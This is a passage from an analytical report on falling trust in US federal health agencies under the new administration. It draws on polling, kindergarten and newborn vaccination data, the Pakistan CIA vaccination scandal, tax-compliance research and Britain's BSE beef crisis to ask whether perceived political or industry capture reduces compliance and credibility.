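| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Are you confident that it gives trustworthy public health information? | 72% (September 2024) to 61% (August 2026) | Not compared here |

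In the Harvard poll, Republicans are about twice as likely as Democrats to trust the CDC. In the KFF poll, Democrats are still somewhat more likely to trust it, probably mainly because KFF asks about vaccines. According to KFF, trust in the agency was high in both parties at the start of the pandemic, then dropped sharply among Republicans as vaccines became a partisan issue. A Republican who likes the agency's new leaders and its advice on diet may still doubt what it publishes about vaccines. A Democrat may think most of its vaccine information is still sound but no longer follow its recommendations.

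Question order may also matter. The Harvard interviewers mentioned President Trump in two questions before they asked about current trust in the CDC. In one of them, they said that his administration had put new people in charge. This may have prompted some people to answer as partisans. The polls also sort people by party differently. Harvard counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while KFF's independents are a much larger group.

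How much Republicans' trust in the CDC rose depends on the starting point. Harvard's first poll was in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when some Republicans may already have begun to trust the agency more. In the 2026 poll, only 52% of Republicans said they had trusted it before he took office. Their trust rose by 15 points from that figure, compared with four points from the March 2025 poll. But people may remember the past in a way that fits their present opinions, so Republicans who now like the CDC may remember it as worse than they thought it was at the time.

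In all the polls, Republicans' gains were much smaller than Democrats' losses. If people simply trusted whichever agencies their own party ran, the gains and losses should have roughly cancelled out, much as they do in Gallup's figures for the executive branch. KFF found no sign of a Republican recovery on vaccines between September 2025 and January 2026. Independents' trust fell 30 points in the Harvard poll. Party loyalty explains that drop poorly because independents have no president of their own, so many of them were probably responding to what the agencies did.

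A general loss of faith in medicine does not explain the decline either. In December 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), answered a question about falling trust in his agency by citing a study of declining trust in doctors and hospitals. But in the Annenberg surveys, 88% of people had confidence in their own doctor or other health provider in September 2024, and 87% did in August 2026. Over that period, the gap between confidence in people's own providers and confidence in the federal agencies roughly doubled.

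Some of the damage spread to bodies that the president does not run. In the Harvard poll, trust fell from 80% to 66% for state health departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones. People may not distinguish carefully between levels of government, or a quarrel over vaccines may make them wary of every official who talks about vaccines.

### A suspicion both parties share

People answer differently when pollsters ask whether an agency is independent rather than whether they trust its advice. In April 2026, KFF (2026) asked how confident people were that the CDC, FDA and EPA could act without interference from outside interests. Only 40% had at least some confidence in the CDC, and 36% in each of the other two. Democrats were more confident in the CDC than Republicans were (47% against 37%), but the parties hardly differed over the FDA and EPA.

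This suspicion also changed little over the first year of the new administration. In a spring 2025 KFF poll, 32% were confident that federal health agencies acted independently (WYDaily, 2025), and by January 2026 the figure was 34%. Republicans, whose party now ran the agencies, were less confident than Democrats (33% against 41%), the opposite of what party loyalty would predict.

People have similar doubts about the industries these agencies regulate. KFF found that 21% of adults trusted drug companies to act in the public's best interest, 25% trusted food and drink companies, and 40% trusted agricultural companies. Majorities in both parties wanted tighter rules on food additives and pesticides. Overall, 75% said there was too little regulation of additives, and 62% still said so after hearing that more regulation could raise food prices.

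All of this suggests that people dislike industry influence whichever party is in power, but "outside interests" can mean almost anything. A Republican may be thinking of vaccine makers, while a Democrat may be thinking of lawyers who sue vaccine makers, or of the president's friends. The same percentage of each party can therefore express concern for opposite reasons. In the spring 2025 poll, The Independent reported, 34% said that federal health agencies paid too much attention to the beliefs of the officials running them when making decisions about vaccines, and 30% said that they paid too much attention to drug companies. The first complaint is about political capture and the second is about industry capture.

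Both KFF polls were also taken during the same presidency, so they show that the suspicion was stable under Trump but not whether it would survive a change of president. Answering the question fully would require polls with the same wording before and after an election.

### Scientists and their bosses

People also distinguish between an agency's staff and the officials the president puts in charge of it. *Stark Divide Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults. In it, 67% were confident that career scientists at the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were giving the public trustworthy information, but only 43% were confident that the agencies' leaders were. Confidence in the agencies themselves was 60% to 62%.

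If people thought industry had captured the whole organisation, they should suspect the scientists too, since scientists evaluate companies' products and can go on to work for them. The gap in trust between leaders and scientists fits better with a worry about political capture, in which new leaders override a staff whom the public still respects. But distrust of leaders is not purely partisan, because people have more confidence in some officials than in others. Confidence in Mehmet Oz, the television doctor who runs the government's health insurance programmes, rose from 33% when he took office to 42%, while confidence in Kennedy stayed at 38%. Looking back, 54% said they had been confident in Anthony Fauci, the best-known federal scientist of the pandemic.

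Annenberg also asked whose advice people would accept if the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US association of children's doctors, disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. The academy led by 42% to 11%, and most of the others were unsure or rejected both. Kennedy had attacked the academy in 2025 for taking money from vaccine makers. Few respondents may have known about this, but it evidently did not put off enough people to erase the academy's lead.

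### Experiments on industry ties

Polls cannot show whether an industry tie itself changes people's judgement, but experiments can. The best known is *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues. They sent American doctors short summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the NIH or no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. Doctors marked down rigorous industry trials as much as sloppy ones, although they should have less reason to worry about who funded a well-designed trial.

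The quality of a trial mattered more to doctors than its funding. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. These doctors were specialists who could judge a trial's design from a summary, which most people reading about a regulator cannot do.

In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), John Besley, Aaron McCright and colleagues asked members of the public to judge research partnerships made up of different combinations of a university, a government agency, a charity and a large company. People thought less of a partnership when it included a company, and adding a university or public agency did little to improve their opinion. The finding is relevant to regulators that depend on companies for data or expertise, because it suggests that a respected partner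 does not make up for a distrusted one.

The effect is weaker when people already know the person with the tie. Susannah Rose and colleagues sent some patients letters about their doctor's industry ties before an appointment (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, 2021). The letters made patients more aware of the ties but did not lower their trust in the doctor or make them more likely to cancel. Patients have years of experience with their doctor to weigh against the letter. Hardly anyone has that kind of experience with a drug regulator, so its industry ties will probably affect trust more.

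None of these experiments included information about which party was in power or tested a regulator's industry ties. They show that ties can lower trust, but not whether ties would matter more than the president's party if people learned about both. A direct test would describe the same regulator to Democrats and Republicans, varying the president's party and whether the regulator had recent industry hires, and measure which changed opinions more.

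### Enforcement style and performance

A regulator might make up for an unpopular president or an awkward industry tie by treating people well or doing its job well. The best experiments on treatment concern police. Lorraine Mazerolle, Tom Tyler and colleagues ran a field trial at 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia. At half of them, officers followed a script that explained the test, asked for the driver's views and thanked the driver. These drivers rated the police as fairer and more legitimate than drivers who had the usual brief test did.

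Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a version of this in Scotland during a police road safety campaign over the 2013–14 festive season. Drivers in the scripted group were less satisfied with the encounter and trusted the officers less. Scottish police may already have been polite, and the script may have made them sound insincere. Whatever the reason, more polite treatment does not reliably raise trust, even face to face.

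An authority that people distrust can still get them to comply if it enforces its rules well. In *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance* (2010), Ingrid Wahl, Barbara Kastlunger and Erich Kirchler asked people to play taxpayers in an invented country. Participants read that its tax authority was either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and the authority was either good or bad at catching cheats. People paid more when the authority was trustworthy, and also when it was good at catching cheats. If it was good at catching cheats but untrustworthy, they paid mainly because they felt forced to. Companies might likewise obey a regulator that looks captured mainly because it can fine them.

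Good performance should help an agency more than politeness does, but only if people recognise it. In *Interpreting Performance Information* (2016), Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew showed Danes figures comparing two hospitals. When the hospitals were labelled public and private, people were more likely to misread figures that contradicted their view of the public sector. If an agency's opponents read its safety record in the same way, a good record will mostly convince people who already trust it.

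### How much each cause explains

No study has varied the president, industry ties, enforcement and performance together, so the evidence gives only a rough idea of how much each contributes to the loss of trust.

The president's name alone has a moderate effect, at least among Democrats. In the citrus experiment, it moved support by 7.5 points. The Annenberg surveys suggest a similar effect nationally. Confidence in each of the CDC, FDA and NIH fell from 72–74% in September 2024 to 67% in February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration, when the new leaders had had little time to change what the agencies told the public. By February 2026 it had dropped another five to seven points. On these figures, the arrival of a new president might account for about half of the fall, and his appointees' later actions for the other half. The Harvard polls, however, found no early drop.

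The drop among Democrats in the Harvard poll, from 92% to 34%, is far larger than any in the citrus experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because a paragraph about an obscure pesticide is a much weaker stimulus than a year of news. But the dismissals, the new schedule and the trust people kept in career scientists suggest that many Democrats were reacting to signs of political capture as well as to the president's party. The drop among independents also suggests this.

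Industry ties explain little of the recent fall in trust in the CDC, because suspicion of outside interests hardly changed over the same period. They probably matter more by keeping trust lower all the time. Roughly six in ten Americans, whichever party they support, doubt that these agencies are independent, and the experiments show that naming a company is enough to make people rate the work lower. An agency that cuts its industry ties is addressing a suspicion that both parties share. Kennedy claimed to be doing this, but he was a partisan appointee replacing another president's choices with his own, and most of the public saw no improvement.

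## Do people and firms comply less?

In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC fell by 27 points in a year, but American parents kept vaccinating their children against measles at almost the same rate. School vaccination rates change slowly, however, and school requirements help keep them up. Choices that parents make freely have changed much more. Firms are a different case because a regulator can fine a firm for ignoring it, while a health agency can only advise a parent.

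### Measles shots and school exemptions

According to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners*, 92.4% of kindergartners in the 2025–26 school year had completed their measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shots, down 0.1 percentage points from the year before. The CDC (2026) said in a press statement that vaccination rates "remained high". Over the same year, the share of kindergartners with an exemption, which lets a child attend school without one or more required vaccines, rose from 3.6% to 4.2% (about 155,000 children).

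Exemptions can rise faster than vaccination falls because many unvaccinated children had no exemption to begin with. About 280,000 kindergartners lacked complete MMR records, and at least 125,000 of them had no exemption of any kind. Some of their parents were probably behind with the paperwork, and others may have skipped the vaccine without telling the school. When parents who had already skipped the vaccine file for an exemption, the number of exemptions rises without any new refusals.

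The MMR figure also reflects old decisions. Most children who started school in autumn 2025 were born around 2020, and American doctors give the first MMR dose at 12 to 15 months, so their parents decided on it in about 2021. A baby born in January 2026, when the CDC announced its shorter schedule, will not start school until 2031. The figure also misses some distrust because states require the shots for school entry, so a parent who has lost faith in the CDC must still either vaccinate the child or go to the trouble of getting an exemption.

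Exemptions are therefore the better guide to what parents think now, and they were rising long before Kennedy took office. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* attributes the increase entirely to religious and personal exemptions, which rose from 1.9% of kindergartners in 2020–21 to 4.0% in 2025–26. The latest rise of 0.6 points is faster than the average of about 0.4 points a year, but it continues an existing trend. MMR coverage has also fallen since 2019–20, when it was 95.2%, and most of that drop came before the dismissals and the new schedule.

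Small losses in compliance still matter. Measles spreads easily once vaccination coverage falls below about 95%, so an agency can fail to prevent outbreaks even when nine in ten families comply. All but 11 states are now below that level. The United States had 285 confirmed measles cases in 2024, 2,289 in 2025 and 2,777 by mid-August 2026. In November 2026 it lost its measles elimination status, as Chatlani (2026) reported in *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*.

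### Hepatitis B shots at birth

Parents decide about the first hepatitis B shot in the hospital, within hours of a birth and with no school requiring proof, so changes of mind should show up almost at once. Nina Masters, a scientist at the health data company Truveta, led a study of 1.34 million US births between January 2018 and June 2026. *Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccination Falls to 65.6% in US Infants* (Hillenbrand, 2026) gives the share of newborns who got the shot within a day.

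| Period | Vaccinated within a day | Federal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79.8% | |
| 2023 | 77.9% | |
| 2024 | 75.4% | |
| 2025 | 69.0% | Kennedy takes office in February; advisers vote in December to drop the universal recommendation |
| January–June 2026 | 65.6% | CDC announces new schedule in January; a court blocks the changes in March |

A 14-point drop in under four years is far larger than any change in the school data. But the decline began in July 2023, under President Biden, and most of it came before the advisers voted. By the end of 2025 the rate had presumably already fallen below that year's average, so the vote may have added little to the decline.

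A larger study in *JAMA*, covering 12.4 million newborns, found the same turning point. The share of babies vaccinated peaked at 83.5% in February 2023 and fell to 73.2% by August 2025, according to *Birth-dose hepatitis B vaccination rates plunged more than 10 percentage points*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The researchers started their comparison in July 2023 because public argument about childhood vaccines grew around then, including a widely circulated podcast episode in which Kennedy discussed the hepatitis B vaccine. They did not attribute the decline to a single cause. Neither study recorded parents' politics or their opinion of the CDC, so neither can show that the parents who refused were those who had lost trust.

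Even so, distrust is a plausible cause. Republicans turned against the CDC during the pandemic, years before Democrats did. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, blames hesitancy, misinformation and confusion among parents who hear conflicting advice from different bodies. Confused parents want to follow the experts but can't tell what they recommend, while distrustful parents know what the experts recommend but think they have the wrong motives.

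Since December 2025 the birth dose has also been a poor test of compliance with the CDC. Kansagra, Baker-White and colleagues (2025) explain in *Outcomes and Implications of ACIP's Vote on the Hepatitis B Vaccine* that the vote left the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative for the virus. A parent who then skipped the shot was acting within the new advice. A Democrat who thought Kennedy had captured the agency might insist on the shot out of distrust, so lost trust could raise vaccination in some families and lower it in others.

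The advice did not change for babies whose mothers had the infection. The share of them who got the shots stayed between 97% and 98% from 2020 to 2025, then dropped to 93.9% in the first half of 2026. This drop would be the clearest sign of lost authority in the data, since the case for the shots is strongest for these babies and nobody in government had questioned it. But the study found only 2,231 infected mothers in eight and a half years, so the drop may reflect only a handful of babies.

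Some parents who refuse the hepatitis B vaccine at birth only want to delay it, which matters less to public health if their children catch up, but a smaller share now do. MedPage Today's *Study Has Warning About Missed Hepatitis B Shots at Birth* (2026) describes 210,000 children who missed the birth dose. Of those born in 2014, 73.2% were fully vaccinated by 18 months, compared with 55.3% of those born in 2023.

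### Pakistan after the CIA's sham vaccination drive

American data cannot separate the effect of distrust in an agency from the effects of everything else that changed after 2020. A scandal in Pakistan offers a clearer test, because it broke suddenly and concerned a single abuse. In 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. With the help of a Pakistani doctor, it organised a vaccination drive there, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound. *The Guardian* exposed the scheme that July, two months after American forces found bin Laden.

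The Pakistani Taliban had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s. They falsely claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They also accused health workers of spying for the CIA, which became believable once a real case was exposed.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured what happened next, using a national household survey that recorded children's vaccinations, birth dates and home districts. They compared children born before the exposure with children born after it. That comparison alone would mix the scandal with anything else that changed in 2011, so they also compared districts where Islamist parties were popular with districts where they were not. Parents in the first kind of district were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and to believe it. If *H* is the share of children vaccinated where support was high and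 *L* the share where it was low, the estimated effect is

(*H* after − *H* before) − (*L* after − *L* before)

Suppose vaccination fell from 60% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 60% in the second. The effect would be 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the original rate. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it works if vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the scandal.

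In Pakistani districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, vaccination rates fell 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th. These are proportional declines, not percentage points, and they compare two extremes, so the average fall across Pakistan was smaller. A one-standard-deviation increase in support was also associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average.

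Parents' refusal explains most of the fall in vaccinations. Frightened health workers could also have stopped visiting hostile areas, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked government records of vaccination drives and found no systematic difference between the two kinds of district after the exposure. The decline was larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the polio vaccine would sterilise Muslim girls. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor.

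A foreign spy agency ran the vaccination drive, not the Pakistani health service, so the scandal wasn't an ordinary case of capture. But parents' suspicion rested on fact. They had learned that someone had used a vaccination campaign for a hidden political purpose, which is the essence of political capture, and they could not tell which other campaigns were genuine.

Vaccination rates stayed stable in districts with little Islamist support, so exposure of the scandal alone does not seem to have been enough to lower them. They fell where a trusted movement kept repeating the story and built false claims on it, particularly in districts where many people did not follow or trust mainstream news. The study can't separate the effect of the exposure from that of the propaganda, because the exposure set off the propaganda, but the pattern suggests that an agency is worst off when it faces both a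 real scandal and an organised opponent.

### Taxpayers, trust and the fear of audits

Tax is a good place to study how distrust and enforcement work together, because taxpayers who refuse to pay risk an audit and a fine, whereas parents in rural Pakistan could refuse a vaccine without a penalty. The best-known account is the "slippery slope" model in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008).

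In Kirchler and colleagues' model, tax compliance depends on power and trust. Power is how able taxpayers think the tax authority is to detect and punish evasion, and trust is their belief that it is benevolent and works for the common good. When both are low, people evade whenever it pays. More power makes them comply because they fear being caught (enforced compliance), and more trust makes them comply because they feel they owe their share (voluntary compliance). Each further increase in power or trust raises compliance by less than the one before.

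Trust affects compliance most when an authority has little power. When its power is at its maximum, changes in trust make no difference because the authority can force everyone to pay. Power likewise makes no difference when trust is at its maximum, because people would pay without audits. Perceived capture should therefore greatly reduce compliance with a weak agency but have little effect on compliance with one that detects and punishes every violation.

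Real tax authorities fall between these extremes, where losing trust can also lead to losing power, hence the name "slippery slope". Taxpayers who have lost trust see a routine audit as hostile, so they feel entitled to hide income. The authority finds less than it expected and audits harder. Honest taxpayers then feel like suspects and cooperate less, for instance by no longer reporting cheats, which weakens the authority's power as well as trust in it. Kirchler and colleagues think an upward spiral is possible but much harder to start, because trust is easier to lose than to win.

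More enforcement can also raise trust, if honest taxpayers see it catching people who cheat. In *Testing the slippery slope framework among self-employed taxpayers*, Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2015) surveyed 476 self-employed people. Those who thought the authority punished cheats fairly also reported more voluntary compliance, partly because they trusted it more. A regulator that looks captured might improve its reputation more by prosecuting a large firm than by publishing a code of ethics.

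The newest large test, *Drivers of tax compliance* (Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues, 2025), surveyed the owners of 1,761 very small Greek businesses, which averaged about three employees. Greece is a hard case for theories of trust, since its tax authority collected less than a tenth of the €10.45 billion it assessed in more than half a million audits between 2016 and 2020. Owners who trusted the authority reported more voluntary compliance, and those who saw it as coercive reported more enforced compliance. Owners who thought it corrupt trusted it less and, through that lower trust, reported less voluntary compliance.

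Corruption is close to capture, so this survey is some of the most direct evidence about perceived capture and firms. But it asked owners why they paid tax, not whether they did. An owner could strongly disagree, for example, that they pay to help the state and fellow citizens, and still pay in full. The survey also questioned each business only once, so an owner who already resented paying tax might have called the authority corrupt for that reason.

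Researchers can observe payments in the laboratory, and players in the tax game that Wahl and colleagues ran paid more to a trustworthy authority. However, the stakes were small and the authority was fictional. The surveys and the experiment have opposite weaknesses but agree, so the model is probably right about the direction of the effect. Neither gives a reliable estimate of how much revenue a real authority would lose.

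Governments have acted on the idea anyway. *Cooperative tax compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) describes schemes in several European countries that replace suspicion with cooperation, under names such as "horizontal monitoring" and "fair-play initiatives". The slippery slope model does not cover the risk that a friendly arrangement between a tax office and a large company wins the company's trust but looks like capture to everyone else.

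### How strongly legitimacy predicts obedience

Tyler's theory that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate has produced far more data than the tax model, mostly about police and courts. Across 55 samples covering about 72,000 people, the average correlation between seeing an authority as legitimate and obeying the law is 0.14, which means that perceived legitimacy accounts for about 2% of the variation in compliance.

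The correlation between fair treatment and legitimacy is much stronger, at 0.47, but people give both opinions in the same interview, and someone who feels positive about the police will tend to score high on both. The direct correlation between fair treatment and compliance is only 0.10. People who feel fairly treated think better of the authority, but they obey it only slightly more.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who is arrested for breaking the law may conclude afterwards that the police are illegitimate. Studies that measure beliefs first and conduct later reduce this problem. Seven such samples, with about 5,400 people, give a somewhat higher correlation of roughly 0.2. That makes it less likely that lawbreaking explains the whole link, but an impulsive person, or one brought up to despise officials, may both doubt the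 law and break it later. In the same kind of study, fair treatment has no reliable effect on compliance except through legitimacy. Many samples also measure compliance by asking people about their own offences, which they may underreport.

A small average effect can hide large effects in particular settings, and the results vary widely between samples. A 2% share also matters to an agency that needs nearly everyone's cooperation, as in measles vaccination. But the figures do not support the idea that an authority loses most of its influence over people when they stop seeing it as legitimate.

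### Banks and nuclear operators

Research on trust and compliance has concentrated on individuals and small businesses. The slippery slope model suggests that large regulated companies differ from both because regulators have more power over them. A regulator can suspend a nuclear operator's licence, for example, and in the United States inspectors work full time at every nuclear plant. That is close to the high-power end of the model, where trust hardly affects compliance.

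In the model's terms, a bank that expects leniency from a supervisor captured by its industry sees the supervisor as less powerful but has no reason to resent it. Perceived political capture reduces trust instead. A company that thinks a hostile government is using the regulator to punish it may do only the legal minimum and contest every order in court.

Regulators are most vulnerable to losing firms' cooperation where they rely on information they can't check themselves. Banks know more about their own loan books than any examiner, and much of nuclear safety depends on operators reporting minor faults before they become serious. A manager who expects the regulator to use a report against the company for political reasons may decide not to report a borderline fault. These omissions would not appear in inspection records or violation counts, which makes them hard to study.

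### When lost trust changes what people do

Vaccine mandates make the largest visible difference. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* reports that MMR coverage among kindergartners ranges from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. Both states voted heavily for President Trump in 2024, so party can't explain much of the gap. West Virginia for decades allowed only medical exemptions, whereas 17% of Idaho's kindergartners have a non-medical exemption. The states may differ in many other ways, but parents in both hear the same national arguments about the CDC, and the rules seem to determine how many can act on them.

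Trusted go-betweens also help maintain compliance. Arxer (2026), in *Differentiated trust*, reports a 2025 survey of 2,716 American parents in which 81% of those sceptical of the CDC still trusted their child's doctor. Many doctors and medical societies rejected the new federal advice and continued to offer every newborn the hepatitis B shot. The insurers' trade body had also promised that its members would cover the earlier list of vaccines without charge through 2026, according to *CHC FAQ on December ACIP Meeting*, a guide from AMGA, an association of medical groups. Parents who stopped following federal advice could therefore still follow their paediatrician's and pay nothing.

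In Pakistan, a doctor had taken part in the scheme and the Taliban accused health workers of spying, so parents had no medical expert who was free of suspicion. That may be why they also avoided doctors for ordinary illnesses. In the United States, by contrast, people's confidence in their own doctors held steady while confidence in federal agencies fell.

Distrust does not always change people's choices, even when they are free to refuse. Participants in the citrus experiment who trusted the EPA less were willing to pay as much as before for orange juice, a familiar product they had bought without harm. A parent deciding whether to accept a newborn's shot has no such experience and is choosing for someone else. Refusing also has no downside for her that day, and she has probably never seen the disease.

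The protection that mandates give depends on state legislatures. In August 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for a shorter childhood vaccine schedule and advised states to review their school requirements. If a state drops its measles requirement, parents there will face a decision much like the one about hepatitis B vaccination at birth, and only the family doctor will be left to persuade those who distrust the vaccine.

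## Are its warnings and reassurances still believed?

Mandates and fines can make people comply with an agency they distrust, but they cannot make people believe it. How much credibility an agency loses depends on whether it is warning or reassuring people, and on whose interests they suspect it serves.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a food agency examines 1,000 possible hazards, of which 200 are real, so each has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the agency speaks. The agency is honest but makes mistakes. It warns about 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the harmless cases, and stays silent or reassures the public about the rest. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls a source like this, better than random but not always right, "less than fully reliable".

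The honest agency issues 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so a listener who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at 180 out of 260, or 69%. It stays silent about 20 real dangers and 720 harmless cases, so its silence lowers the chance to 20 out of 740, or about 3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a warning:

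(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that industry has captured the agency, and assumes that a captured agency never warns. On average, the agency is then honest in half of the cases, where it issues 90 correct warnings and 40 false ones. A warning still means a 69% chance of danger, because only an honest agency warns. But the silences now cover 110 real dangers and 760 harmless cases, so silence means a 13% chance of danger.

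The listener might instead suspect that the agency serves people who gain from alarm, such as officials who want a bigger budget, and that if so it always warns. Warnings then cover 190 real dangers and 440 harmless cases, so the chance of danger after a warning is only 30%. Only an honest agency ever stays silent, so silence is as reassuring as before.

| What the listener suspects | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
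|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agency is honest | 69% | 3% |
| 50% chance that it never warns | 69% | 13% |
| 50% chance that it always warns | 30% | 3% |
| 50% chance that it warns only reluctantly | 73% | 10% |

The last row relaxes the least realistic assumption, that a captured agency ignores the facts. Even an agency that protects an industry will usually speak up if the evidence is bad enough, so this row assumes it warns about 30% of real dangers and 1% of harmless cases. A warning from an agency suspected of this kind of capture is then slightly stronger evidence than one from an agency everyone trusts. If the listener were certain of the capture, a warning would mean an 88% chance of danger, because such an agency hardly ever raises a false alarm.

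The calculation also shows how events should change the suspicion of capture. Suppose the agency that may never warn reassures people about a hazard that turns out to be real. An honest agency would have missed the danger one time in ten, but a captured one would have missed it every time. A listener's suspicion of capture should therefore rise from 50% to 91%, or from 10% to 53%.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes doubt about information from biases in reasoning. People can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give little weight to a reassurance from a source they do not fully trust.

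The example does assume that everyone starts with the same view of the hazard. People who start with different views may draw opposite conclusions about the agency from the same statement. The philosopher Erik Olsson built a model, set out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), in which belief and trust change together. Let *P* be a person's confidence in a claim and *R* the reliability she expects of the source, where 1 means always right and 0.5 means no better than a coin toss. Once the source makes the claim, her confidence becomes

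*R* × *P* ÷ (*R* × *P* + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *P*))

Her estimate of *R* then rises if she already found the claim likely and falls if she did not. For example, two shoppers both expect a ministry to be right 70% of the time, and both hear it call beef safe. The first, who was already 80% sure it was safe, becomes 90% sure and thinks slightly better of the ministry (0.72, if her opinion of it was moderately firm). The second, who was only 20% sure, becomes 37% sure but thinks slightly worse of the ministry (0.67). If a person's estimate of *R* falls below 0.5, a reassurance makes them more worried.

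Repetition can widen differences in which sources people believe. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how people's beliefs affect which testimony they find credible, and that testimony then strengthens their beliefs. After enough rounds, they may trust only sources that support the limited evidence they started with.

### Speaking against one's own interest

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, tested whether a message is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest. Participants read the views of either a criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

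*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. Listeners may think that the speaker's background has distorted his view of the facts (knowledge bias), or that he knows the facts but will not state them honestly (reporting bias). In the experiments, speakers who took a position listeners did not expect from them seemed less biased and changed more minds. Cultural capture, in which regulators sincerely come to think like the industry, would produce knowledge bias. Listeners who suspect a regulator of hoping for an industry job will expect reporting bias, which they are likely to resent more than knowledge bias.

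The effect also applies to reassurances. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), the political scientist Adam Berinsky studied the false rumour that President Obama's health law would set up "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction was most effective when it came from a Republican, who had a political reason to let the rumour spread, and it persuaded people whatever their politics.

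The effect of distrusting a source may also fade faster than the effect of its message. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. One, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, a net 23% of students had moved towards the article's view when the source was trusted, and 7% when it was distrusted. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument without connecting it to its source.

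None of these experiments involved a regulator, and most used messages that people read only once. They also made the speaker's interest obvious, whereas people often disagree about which way a regulator leans. A warning that one listener thinks goes against the regulator's interest may therefore look self-serving to another.

### British ministers and beef

Britain's BSE crisis was a case of repeated reassurance followed by a sudden warning. The ministry that spoke for food safety also looked after farmers, so people had a reason to suspect it. In May 1990, as worry about the cattle disease grew, the agriculture minister John Gummer tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In that quarter the average person ate 5.13 ounces of beef and veal a week, 9% less than the 5.62 ounces of a year earlier, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

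Beef's share of household spending on meat stayed down after the BSE headlines had passed. Burton, Young and Cromb (1999), in *Meat consumers' long-term response to perceived risks associated with BSE*, used newspaper coverage to estimate how much of the change in spending was due to BSE. At its worst, in the spring of 1990, the scare took 5.4 percentage points off beef's share, which would otherwise have been about 31%. At the end of 1995 the loss was still 4.8 points. The model fitted better when the effect of old articles never faded than when it did. Ministers said throughout these years that beef was safe, so their reassurances did not undo the damage. However, the model counts reassuring and alarming articles alike, so it cannot show whether shoppers would have bought even less beef without the reassurances.

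Public trust in the reassurances fell further before the government changed its position. The Independent reported that beef sales began to fall in autumn 1995, after a former government medical adviser said he would not eat beef. By February 1996 households were buying 104 grams of beef per person per week, down from 133 a year earlier.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE had probably passed to people, causing a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Shoppers believed him at once and bought less beef. In April the average person bought 68 grams a week, 36% less than in April 1995 (Hansard, 1997). A separate survey for the meat industry, in Hansard's *Beef consumption* (1996), found falls of 20% to 27% between late March and June. In Burton and colleagues' second dataset, beef lost 12.9 percentage points of its share of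 meat spending in April 1996, more than twice the largest effect in 1990.

This fits the worked example, in which a warning keeps its force even if people suspect the agency of serving industry. But the warning was also frightening in itself, and beef sales fell even in countries where British ministers had never reassured anyone. According to European Sources Online, retailers' associations said that Greek sales initially dropped by almost 80%, and Italian sales fell by about 30%. The size of the British fall therefore reflects the threat at least as much as any distrust of the government. Fast-food chains and food manufacturers also spread the warning by quickly announcing that they used only imported beef.

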